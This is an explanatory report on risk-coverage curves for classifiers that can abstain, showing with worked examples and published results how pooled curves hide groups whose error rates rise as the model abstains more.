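# Risk-coverage curves by group as a measure of fairness in models that can abstain

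## How models that can abstain are scored

A risk-coverage curve is a graph for judging prediction models that may decline to answer. It plots the error rate on the cases a model answers against the share of cases it answers. Machine learning researchers use these curves mainly to compare classifiers, which assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "fluid around the lung" or "no fluid" for a chest X-ray. An evaluator can also draw a separate curve for each group of people to check whether a model works equally well for all of them.

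An ordinary classifier gives a prediction for every case, including cases where it does little better than guess. A classifier with a reject option can abstain, or give no prediction. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two situations that call for abstaining. A case may be ambiguous, because the available information does not separate the categories or the model is too simple to separate them. Or a case may be so unlike the training data that the model has no sound basis for a prediction.

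Abstention makes most sense where errors can have serious consequences and someone else can take over the case. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine and criminal justice as examples, where a model that abstains can pass the case to a human expert. The expert then spends time only on the cases the model has left open. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arrangement to large language models, which answer the questions they are likely to get right and flag the rest for a person. The arrangement depends on someone taking up the open cases, because otherwise an abstention is a refusal of service.

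How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the losses assigned to errors and abstentions. Chow (1970) worked out the rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Suppose a correct prediction has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of *t*, between 0 and 1. If the most likely category has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and abstaining has a loss of *t*. Answering therefore has no greater expected loss than abstaining when *p* is at least 1 − *t*. For example, if the loss from sending a case to an expert is a tenth of the loss from an error, the model should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

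### Confidence scores and thresholds

Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, but real models only estimate them. In practice, a model gives each prediction a confidence score, which can be used to rank cases from most to least certain. The operator sets a threshold, and the model abstains on every case that scores below it. For a neural network, the usual score is the highest probability it computes for any category. The many alternatives include the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely categories and, for language models, a confidence figure that the model writes next to its answer.

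Only the order of the scores matters for the curve. Doubling every score and the threshold doesn't change which people the model answers. Luo and colleagues therefore separate the task of ordering cases from calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that gives every case a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help choose which cases to refer. Conversely, scores that are all far too high can still rank every correct prediction above every wrong one, and then a suitable threshold will remove all the errors.

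### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe a model at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only. Write *N* for the number of cases, *s* for the confidence score of a case and τ (tau) for the threshold, so that the model answers whenever *s* ≥ τ. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of cases with } s \ge \tau}{N}$$

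$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions with } s \ge \tau}{\text{number of cases with } s \ge \tau}$$

When the threshold is low enough for the model to answer everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk equals the ordinary error rate, called the full-coverage error. When the threshold is above every score, the model answers nothing and selective risk is undefined because its denominator is zero. At slightly lower thresholds, selective risk is based on only a few predictions and can fluctuate sharply.

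Selective risk is the error rate among the people who received a prediction, so its denominator shrinks as the model abstains more. A selective risk of 5% means that the model was wrong for 5% of the people it made predictions for, not 5% of all the people in the data.

"Coverage" means something different in conformal prediction, where a method returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. There, it is how often the set contains the right answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), which studies abstention in image classifiers, explicitly distinguishes the two meanings. They are easy to mix up in work on fairness because researchers in both areas report results for the worst-served group. For example, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) is about prediction sets. A coverage of 60% in that paper's sense means that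 40% of the sets miss the right answer, while in this report it means that the model gives no answer in 40% of cases.

### Tracing the curve

Suppose a classifier makes predictions for 1,000 people and 120 of them are wrong. An evaluator ranks the people by confidence score and divides them into five bands of 200, from most confident (band 1) to least confident (band 5). Bands 1 to 5 contain 8, 11, 18, 30 and 53 errors, respectively. With a high threshold, the model answers only for people in band 1. Each time the operator lowers the threshold, the model answers for one more band.

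| Bands answered | People answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 400 | 19 | 40% | 4.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 600 | 37 | 60% | 6.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 800 | 67 | 80% | 8.4% |
| 1 to 5 | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12.0% |

Plotting the last two columns gives a coarse risk-coverage curve of five points, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. If all 1,000 people had different scores, the evaluator could move the threshold past one person at a time and get 1,000 points.

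The curve falls from right to left as the model abstains more. At 80% coverage, the model withholds its 200 least confident predictions, 53 of which were wrong, and selective risk drops from 12.0% to 8.4%. All 200 now go to a reviewer, including the 147 that were correct. Lowering coverage from 80% to 60% adds another 200 abstentions but removes only 30 more errors.

Selective risk does not have to fall as a model abstains more. Dropping a band lowers it only if that band's error rate is higher than the error rate for all the predictions answered up to and including that band. That is always the case here. Band 5 has an error rate of 26.5%, well above the 12.0% for bands 1 to 5 together, and even band 2, at 5.5%, is above the 4.8% for bands 1 and 2 together. If a model's confident predictions are wrong more often than its less confident ones, abstaining more raises selective risk.

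We can judge a curve by comparing it with the curves that two hypothetical rankings would produce. If the scores carried no information about correctness, the model would in effect abstain at random, and the curve would on average be flat at 12.0%. If the scores were perfect, all 120 errors would be at the bottom of the ranking, so selective risk would be zero up to 88% coverage and then climb to 12.0% at full coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, make this comparison for a neural network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The network's error was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would have reduced the error to zero at 71% coverage.

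The curve thus depends on both the classifier and the confidence score, and one can change while the other stays fixed. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports results for three confidence scores applied to the same predictions, which contained 708 errors on 10,000 test images. One score was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the categories. When the predictions were ranked by entropy, the most confident 9,000 contained 281 errors, the top 8,000 contained 98, the top 7,000 contained 43 and the top 5,000 contained 8. Selective risk therefore fell from 7.1% at full coverage to under 0.2% at half coverage. At half coverage, a score that combined three signals left 34 errors, and one based only on distances between image features left 48.

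A deployed system operates at a single point on its curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this the working point, and they separate reporting the risk there from comparing methods over all thresholds. An operator can choose a working point by coverage or by risk. An operator with reviewers for 200 of the 1,000 people would run the model at 80% coverage and accept a selective risk of 8.4%. If the operator instead tolerates errors on at most 5% of the answers, the highest coverage available among the five points in the table is 40%.

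With either choice, the operator has to set the threshold on one set of cases and then apply it to another, so the coverage and risk in use will differ somewhat from the plan. Some procedures build in a safety margin for this reason. In *ShiftGuard*, a threshold chosen for a maximum error of 5% led the model to answer 84.8% of the test images, with an observed error of 2.05%.

### Other versions of the same curve

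Many papers plot accuracy instead of error. Accuracy is one minus selective risk, so an accuracy-coverage curve is the risk-coverage curve turned upside down. The five points above become 96.0%, 95.2%, 93.8%, 91.6% and 88.0%. Jones and colleagues use this form. Other papers put the share of rejected cases on the horizontal axis, which flips the curve from left to right. Readers have to check which version a paper uses before deciding whether high or low is good.

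The curve also works for regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as blood pressure or price. Each prediction is usually scored by its squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value, instead of as right or wrong. Selective risk is then the mean squared error over the answered cases, and coverage is defined as before.

*An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) introduced the reject option for machines that read printed characters, and Chow's 1970 paper described the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections as a curve. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" and described a risk-coverage trade-off. In 2018, Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as a single measure of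 how well a confidence score performs.

Chow's curve differs slightly from the modern one because Chow divided the errors by all the characters, including those rejected. By that measure, the model above has an error rate of 6.7% at 80% coverage, since 67 of 1,000 people receive a wrong prediction. Its selective risk is 8.4%, since only 800 people receive a prediction.

### What the pooled curve leaves out

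The analysis so far treats the 1,000 people as one population, so the curve in the table is a pooled curve. To assess group fairness, an evaluator computes a statistic, such as the error rate, separately for each group and checks how much the results differ. The groups are often broad legal or social categories such as sex or ethnicity. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises the use of such broad groups because it can hide disparities between smaller subgroups. Only the evaluator needs to know who belongs to which group. For example, an evaluator can compare a face recognition system's accuracy for women and men even if the system receives only a photograph.

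A pooled risk-coverage curve cannot replace a comparison of the groups' own curves, because pooled selective risk is an average of the groups' selective risks, weighted by each group's share of the answered cases. A large group with a low error rate can therefore keep the average low even when a small group has a high one. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) describes this effect in a system that must keep its pooled error below a target, where groups with error rates under the target offset groups with error rates over it.

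Raising the abstention threshold changes both the error rates and the weights. Jones and colleagues tested classifiers on five image and text datasets and found that average accuracy improved on all of them as coverage fell. Accuracy for the worst-off group did not reliably improve, and on one dataset it fell as the average rose, a decline that the pooled curve would not show.

The same doubt applies to the worked example. Of its 1,000 people, 800 are in group A and 200 are in group B, and at 80% coverage the model still makes 67 errors. The pooled curve shows how many errors remain after the model abstains but not which group they are in, so it would pass through the same point whether all 67 errors were in group A or all were in group B.

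## Drawing one curve for each group

In the worked example, an evaluator who knows each person's group can split the 67 errors at 80% coverage by group. Group A has 37 errors among the 670 people the model answers, and group B has 30 among 130. Selective risk is therefore 5.5% for A and 23.1% for B, while the pooled figure is 8.4%. Repeating this count at every threshold gives each group its own risk-coverage curve.

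### Groups, scores and test data

The evaluator has to choose the groups before looking at the results. A group may be everyone who shares a characteristic such as sex or age range, but some researchers also divide people by the correct answer. Jones and colleagues do this with chest X-rays. One of their groups is patients who have fluid around the lung and no support device such as a chest tube. They all have the condition, so the group's error rate is the share of cases the model misses. An error rate for all patients without a device would combine those misses with false alarms.

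The choice of confidence score also needs to be fixed, because it can change the gap between groups while leaving overall performance much the same. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, compared four scores for a network that rates breast density. They measured performance by kappa, which is agreement with the correct ratings beyond what chance would produce. When they ranked cases by the network's highest probability, the disparity in kappa between types of scanner grew from 0.064 to 0.082 as they raised the share of excluded cases from 1% to 25%. When they ranked cases by how much the probabilities varied over 100 randomised runs of the network, the disparity shrank from 0.061 to 0.040.

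The evaluator needs test cases that the model was not trained on, each labelled with the correct answer and a group. If the evaluation also covers particular working points, their thresholds should come from a separate set of cases, as they would in use. Sahoo and colleagues set thresholds on 1,199 bird photographs and measured coverage and risk on another 5,794. The cases used to set a threshold for a chosen coverage need no labels, because coverage depends only on the scores.

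### Sorting the cases and moving the threshold

With these choices made, the computation has four steps:

1. Sort the cases from all groups together, from highest to lowest confidence.
2. Go down the list and keep two running totals for each group, one of cases answered and one of errors.
3. At each threshold, divide a group's answered cases by its size to get its group coverage, and divide its errors by its answered cases to get its selective risk.
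4. Record the pooled coverage at the same threshold.

Sorting the cases once is enough to compute the whole curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that some software packages then use running totals instead of recounting the answered cases at every threshold. Keeping all the groups in one list also ensures that each row of results describes one threshold applied to everybody.

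When several cases have the same score, a threshold admits either all of them or none. Sorting software still puts tied cases in some order, so code that records a point after every case will report results that no threshold can produce. Suppose the 200 people in band 1 all had the same score and the data file listed group A first. The first 180 people in the sorted list would all be from A, and the pooled curve would show a selective risk of 1.1% at 18% coverage. But the first point an operator could reach is a risk of 4.0% at 20% coverage.

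This happens with real data too. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, plain sorting gave an error rate of 4.6% for the most confident 1% of fields taken from receipts, but a threshold could achieve only 7.1%. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) identifies the same fault in code by Geifman and colleagues, where the arbitrary order of tied cases adds noise to the curve.

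The remedy is to record a point only where the score changes. To get a value in between, the evaluator can count a fraction of the tied block as answered. At 30% pooled coverage, for example, all of band 1 and half of band 2 would count. The resulting numbers are the averages an operator would get by choosing half of band 2 at random.

The evaluator must also decide how to draw the curve below the lowest coverage that a threshold can reach. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* describes code by Corbière and colleagues that sets risk to zero there, which rewards a method for having many ties among its most confident cases. The paper's own code instead keeps risk at its last measured value down to zero coverage.

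Another problem with group curves is that a small group runs out of answered cases before a large one does. Sahoo and colleagues do not report risk for a group with fewer than 25 answered images. Any such minimum depends on a judgement about sampling error.

### The two curves in the worked example

The five confidence bands contain the following people and errors.

| Band | People in A | Errors in A | People in B | Errors in B |
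|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 180 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 | 175 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 165 | 10 | 35 | 8 |
| 4 | 150 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 (least confident) | 130 | 43 | 70 | 10 |
| Total | 800 | 80 | 200 | 40 |

Adding up the bands from the top gives the points on each curve.

| Bands answered | Pooled coverage | Pooled risk | A's coverage | A's risk | B's coverage | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
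| 1 | 20% | 4.0% | 22.5% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 40% | 4.8% | 44.4% | 2.0% | 22.5% | 26.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 60% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 80% | 8.4% | 83.8% | 5.5% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

As pooled coverage falls from 100% to 20%, group A's error rate falls from 10.0% to 1.1%, while group B's rises from 20% to 30%. B's error rate is twice A's at full coverage and 27 times A's at 20% pooled coverage. Abstention helps group A because most of the model's errors there are in the low-confidence bands. In group B, the model is wrong more often when its confidence is high than when it is low, so dropping each band removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the errors.

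B's 30% error rate comes from 6 errors among 20 people. The minimum that Sahoo and colleagues use would exclude this point, so B's curve would begin with the 45 people answered in bands 1 and 2. B's error rate would still rise as coverage falls, from 20.0% at full coverage to 26.7% for those 45 people.

### How the pooled curve averages the groups

Nothing in the pooled column suggests a problem with group B, because pooled risk falls at every step. A formula for the weighted average behind it shows how B's errors drop out of sight. Let π_g be group *g*'s share of all cases, let *C*_g and *R*_g be its coverage and selective risk, and let *C* and *R* be the pooled figures. Then

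$$R(\tau) = \sum_g w_g(\tau)\,R_g(\tau), \qquad w_g(\tau) = \frac{\pi_g\,C_g(\tau)}{C(\tau)}$$

The weight *w*_g is the group's share of the answered cases. At full coverage, B's weight is its population share of 0.2, and the pooled risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. At 20% pooled coverage, the model answers only 10% of B, so B's weight is 0.2 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.1. The pooled risk is then 0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.0%.

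If B had still made up a fifth of the answered cases at 20% pooled coverage, pooled risk would have been 6.9%. The other 2.9 percentage points of the apparent improvement come from B, the group with more errors, making up a smaller share of the answered cases. Pooled risk can fall even when neither group's error rate does. If the error rates had stayed at 10% for A and 20% for B at every threshold, the same change in shares would have lowered pooled risk from 12% to 11%.

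An operator who relies on the pooled curve could therefore meet a 5% risk limit and still serve B badly. At 40% coverage, the pooled risk is 4.8%, but B's risk is 26.7%.

### Which coverage to put on the horizontal axis

Each row of the table has three coverage figures, so the evaluator must choose which one to plot the group risks against. The choice determines which points a reader compares.

When the horizontal axis shows pooled coverage, a vertical line through the graph represents one threshold shared by all groups. It crosses each group's curve at the error rate that group would have if the operator used this threshold to answer a given share of all cases. The operator can apply the threshold without knowing anyone's group. In the worked example, the error rate at 20% pooled coverage is 1.1% for A and 30.0% for B.

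If the horizontal axis shows each group's own coverage, a vertical line compares the groups at equal answer rates. The model can answer 22.5% of A using band 1 alone, but it has to use bands 1 and 2 to answer 22.5% of B. At that coverage, the risk is 1.1% for A and 26.7% for B. To equalize answer rates in practice, the operator would need a separate threshold for each group and would have to know which group each new person belongs to.

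| Comparison | Answered in A | Answered in B | A's risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled coverage of 20% | 180 | 20 | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Own coverage of 22.5% | 180 | 45 | 1.1% | 26.7% |
| Pooled coverage of 60% | 520 | 80 | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| Own coverage of 65% | 520 | 130 | 3.3% | 23.1% |

The gap is smaller at equal answer rates here only because B's risk falls as the model answers more often for that group. If the less-answered group's risk instead rose with its answer rate, raising that rate to match the other group's would make the gap larger.

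Changing the groups' shares of the test data also moves the curves plotted against pooled coverage, but not those plotted against each group's own coverage. If A and B each had 500 people, with each group's error rates and spread over the bands unchanged, the threshold below band 1 would give a pooled coverage of 16.25% instead of 20%. Every other point on the pooled-coverage axis except full coverage would move too. When evaluators balance the groups in a test set to get better estimates for the smaller one, pooled coverage in that set therefore no longer matches pooled coverage in use.

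A third option is to plot risk against the threshold. This suits an operator who has already adopted a rule such as "answer only at 90% confidence or above" and wants to know how it affects each group. A vertical line again marks one shared threshold, so it compares the same group risks as a line on the pooled-coverage axis. Only the spacing of the points differs. But that spacing depends on the scale of the scores, so two models that rank cases identically can produce different-looking graphs, and a wide stretch of the axis may contain very few cases.

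Much of the published work applies one threshold to all groups. Jones and colleagues plot each group's accuracy against pooled coverage and show each group's coverage in a second graph underneath. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as pooled coverage fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. Sahoo and colleagues also use pooled coverage, and Lu and colleagues report disparities by the share of all cases excluded.

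Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, plot results against the uncertainty threshold, with uncertainty rescaled to run from 0 to 100. One test compares skin lesion classifiers on patients under 60 and patients aged 60 or over. An ordinary model began with a large accuracy gap between the age groups, which narrowed as the researchers filtered out uncertain predictions. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups began with a smaller gap, but filtering widened it.

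Readers can't always tell which kind of coverage a paper's curves use. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Bu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines coverage over all samples but doesn't specify whether its group curves use that overall coverage or each group's own. An evaluator can also switch to each group's own coverage by accident, because standard risk-coverage software treats a group as the whole population when run on that group's data alone.

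A horizontal line through the graph instead compares the share of each group that the model could answer at the same error rate. With an error limit of 5% for each group, the model could answer 65% of A, at a risk of 3.3%, but nobody in B, whose risk never falls below 20%. Setting thresholds by group to meet a common error limit can therefore leave the worse-served group with few or no answers.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests group-specific thresholds on a set of science questions grouped by difficulty. They reduced violations from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than under a single threshold.

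### Which errors to count

The worked example counts every wrong prediction equally. Other measures can reverse the ranking of the groups. Suppose the model predicts whether a person has a disease, and its results at full coverage break down as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 80 of 800 | 70 of 200 |
| Correct positive predictions | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 |
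| Missed cases | 30 | 30 |
| Error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |

The model serves B worse when judged by error rate, but it serves A worse when judged by precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Only half of the people in A who receive a positive result have the disease. A's low error rate is also weak evidence of the model's skill. Only a tenth of the group has the disease, so predicting "no disease" for everyone in A would give the same 10% error rate.

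Bu and colleagues favour precision where a false positive is especially harmful, as in criminal sentencing. They trained a model to predict income from census data and found that as coverage fell, its overall accuracy rose but its precision for the worse-off sex declined. Pooled precision is still a weighted mean of the group figures, but each group's weight is its share of the positive predictions the model makes when it doesn't abstain.

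In the chest X-ray data, the choice of measure can change which patients seem to be at a disadvantage. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to treat the tube as a sign of fluid. It will then tend to miss fluid in patients without a tube and raise false alarms for patients with one. Jones and colleagues highlight the missed cases, because these patients may not yet have been diagnosed or treated. Bu and colleagues compare precision and find that the worst case is patients with a device but no fluid.

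With more than two categories, an overall error rate can also hide a problem with a rare one. In the skin lesion test, Mehta and colleagues found that filtering raised the balanced model's overall accuracy for both age groups but lowered one group's accuracy on dermatofibroma, a rare type of lesion in the data.

For regression, the usual measure is squared error. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), Shah, Bu and colleagues predicted people's annual medical expenses and plotted the mean squared error separately for women and men under a shared threshold. As coverage fell, the error decreased for women, who were the majority in the data, but increased for men.

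Squared error weights large misses more heavily, so it depends on the size of the quantity as well as the quality of the prediction. A 10% miss gives a squared error of 10,000 on a $1,000 bill and 1,000,000 on a $10,000 bill. A group with higher expenses can therefore appear worse served even if the model is equally accurate in percentage terms.

Some applications, such as ranking loan applicants by their risk of default, depend mainly on putting people in the right order. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) measure performance on the answered cases by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen negative one. This AUC differs from the ranking quality of a confidence score, which concerns whether correct predictions have higher confidence than wrong ones.

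AUC has an advantage when positives are much rarer in one group than another, because it does not depend directly on their proportion. *SubROC* (2025), which describes a method for finding groups where a classifier performs unusually, tested this by reversing the scores for one small group. A search based on AUC found the group, but searches based on the area under the precision-recall curve and on average ranking loss did not, partly because both measures shift with the balance of positives and negatives.

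However, the weighted-mean identity does not hold for AUC, because AUC compares pairs of people and a pair can span two groups. In the disease example, the 150 people with the disease and the 850 without it form 127,500 pairs, of which 60,800 contain one person from each group. These pairs count towards the pooled AUC but not towards either group's AUC. A model that gave everyone in B a higher predicted risk than everyone in A would order 50,400 of them correctly, even if its predictions did not separate sick from healthy people within either group.

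## Why the curves of two groups separate

As the model in the worked example abstains more, group A's error rate falls and group B's rises. The model applies the same confidence threshold to both groups, so the difference must come from how confidence relates to errors within each group. Jones and colleagues analyse this relation using the margin, a number that combines a prediction's confidence with whether the prediction was right.

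### The margin

The margin of a prediction is its confidence score if the prediction is correct, and the negative of that score if it is wrong. A confident correct prediction has a large positive margin, a confident error has a large negative one, and a low-confidence prediction has a margin near zero. Some papers, including the one by Sahoo and colleagues, instead use "margin" for the gap between a model's scores for its top two categories, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct.

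The definition needs confidence scores that are never negative. For a two-category classifier, Jones and colleagues convert the highest probability *p* into ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at *p* = 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. The conversion keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

A threshold τ divides the margins into three parts. The model answers correctly where the margin is τ or more, answers wrongly where it is −τ or less, and abstains in between. If *F*(*x*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of *x* or less, and the margins vary continuously, then

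$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{F(-\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

The denominator is the group's coverage. The distribution of margins in a group therefore fixes every point on that group's curve.

In the worked example, suppose the five bands have confidence scores of 5 (most confident) down to 1. The margins are then as follows.

| Margin | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
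|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 43 | 87 | 130 | 155 | 170 | 178 |
| People in B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 27 | 19 | 14 |

At a threshold of 4, the model answers only the cases in the two columns at each end. Group A has 7 errors among 355 answers (2.0%) and group B has 12 among 45 (26.7%), as before.

Raising the threshold removes both errors and correct predictions. The error rate falls if this removes a larger share of the remaining errors than of the remaining correct predictions. When the threshold goes from 1 to 2, group A loses 54% of its errors (43 of 80) and 12% of its correct predictions (87 of 720). Group B loses 25% of its errors (10 of 40) and 38% of its correct predictions (60 of 160).

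### When abstaining helps a group and when it hurts

Jones and colleagues prove a simple rule for margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of *F* is concave up to the mean. As one moves left through the tail of such a distribution, each equal small step contains a larger fraction of the cases that remain. Normal and uniform distributions meet both conditions, and so do some distributions with two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread.

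Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% at full coverage, and never raises it if it starts below 50%.

When a group's accuracy is above 50%, the centre of its distribution is to the right of zero, so the errors lie further out in their tail than the correct predictions do in theirs. Each increase in the threshold therefore removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. When accuracy is below 50%, the correct predictions lie further out, so each increase removes a larger share of them.

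For example, if margins are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises from 84% at full coverage to 96% at a threshold of 1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%.

Group B in the worked example starts at 80% accuracy and still gets worse. The rule doesn't apply to B because its margins are not symmetric. Most are small and positive, but there is a long left tail of confident errors.

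Jones and colleagues also show that, for some skewed distributions, accuracy that rises under the symmetric version still rises when the right tail is longer, and accuracy that falls under the symmetric version still falls when the left tail is longer. Neither result covers group B, which starts above 50% and has a longer left tail, so starting above 50% does not guarantee that abstention will help.

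### The evidence from five datasets

In each of the five datasets that Jones and colleagues used, a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct answer. They formed a group for each combination of answer and cue, and defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. They used image networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) for the photographs and X-rays, and the language model BERT for the text.

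| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | Blond or not | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds (birds pasted onto backgrounds) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Fluid but no device | Mixed |
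| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments with a mention | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Entailed, contradictory or neutral | Words such as "never" | Neutral pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

The CelebA result fits the 50% rule because the worst group's accuracy there is below 50% at full coverage. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group starts above 50% but has a longer left tail, and its accuracy first rises and then falls as the model abstains more. The theory doesn't explain this reversal, which the paper leaves open.

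On MultiNLI, abstention helped every group, but not equally. Halving coverage cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the second-worst group's by more than three quarters.

The results did not depend on one particular confidence score. The researchers repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and treats stable outputs as confident. The worst groups showed similar trends, with a more marked drop on Waterbirds.

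These datasets don't show how common the problem is. The researchers chose them because earlier work had found that models rely on the misleading cues. They also selected the CheXpert training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. Some of the worst groups were very small. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

### Two reference curves

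A group with more errors before abstention will usually have more errors after it too. To separate this initial difference from the effect of the ranking, Jones and colleagues compare each model with two hypothetical ones. Both make the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions as the real model at every threshold, so all three share one pooled curve. The three models differ only in which groups those predictions come from.

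The group-agnostic reference spreads abstentions without regard to group. An evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Count the pooled correct predictions and errors that remain at the threshold.
2. Divide each count by its value at full coverage to get the share of correct predictions kept and the share of errors kept.
3. Apply these two shares to every group's full-coverage counts.
4. Compute each group's error rate from the results.

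At 80% pooled coverage in the worked example, the model keeps 733 of 880 correct predictions (83.3%) and 67 of 120 errors (55.8%). The reference applies these same two rates to each group. Group B starts with 160 correct predictions and 40 errors, so the reference keeps about 133 correct predictions and 22 errors. B's error rate would then be 14.4%, compared with 23.1% for the real model. A's error rate would be 6.9%, compared with 5.5% for the real model.

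The Robin Hood reference instead favours the worst group as much as possible. Starting from full coverage, the evaluator goes through the cases in order of increasing confidence. Each time the real model drops an error, the reference drops one from the group that currently has the lowest accuracy. Each time the real model drops a correct prediction, the reference drops one from the group that currently has the highest accuracy. At 80% coverage, this brings the error rate of both groups in the worked example to about 8.4%. B could keep 160 correct predictions, which is all of them, and 15 errors, while A kept 573 correct predictions and 52 errors.

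| Pooled coverage | B's risk, real model | B's risk, group-agnostic | B's risk, Robin Hood (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 23.1% | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 25.0% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 26.7% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 30.0% | 7.1% | 4.0% |

Both references require knowing the correct answers and everyone's group in advance, so they are useful for diagnosis but can't be deployed. If a group does worse than it would under the group-agnostic reference, the confidence scores must separate errors from correct predictions less well in that group than in the population overall, so the group's higher starting error rate doesn't fully explain its results.

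The group-agnostic reference is a modest standard. At 80% coverage, it still leaves B with twice A's error rate. It also covers slightly less of B (78%) than of A (81%), because B has more errors to drop. Even so, the worst group's accuracy was well below the reference on all five datasets, including MultiNLI, where abstention did improve that group's accuracy.

### Why gaps at full coverage tend to grow

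The shortfall is hard to avoid when groups start with very different error rates. The model first abstains on the cases with margins closest to zero. If the margins are distributed smoothly, about half of these cases are errors. A group with many errors therefore needs many cases near zero to lose its errors at the same proportional rate as the other groups.

Jones and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. Let *f* be the density of margins at zero, which measures how many of a group's cases lie close to the border between right and wrong. Suppose the worst group and the remaining groups combined both start above 50% accuracy. To do at least as well as the group-agnostic reference at every threshold, the worst group must satisfy

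$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{full-coverage error of the others}}{\text{full-coverage error of the worst group}}$$

If the worst group's error rate is 30% and the other groups' is 10%, the worst group needs at least three times their density near zero. This is harder to achieve when the initial disparity is larger.

A group can meet the condition and still fall short of the reference. In the worked example, the lowest band contains 35% of B and 16% of A, a ratio of slightly more than two, and B's error rate is twice A's. B roughly meets the condition but falls short because 60 of its 70 cases in that band are correct.

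If the margins in the two groups have the same log-concave shape (such as a normal curve) and the same spread, and differ only by a shift, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold. CheXpert-device comes close to this case. If the shapes match but the spreads differ, the worst group can do at least as well as the reference at every threshold only if its margins are less spread out than the other group's. On Waterbirds, the worst group's margins are more spread out.

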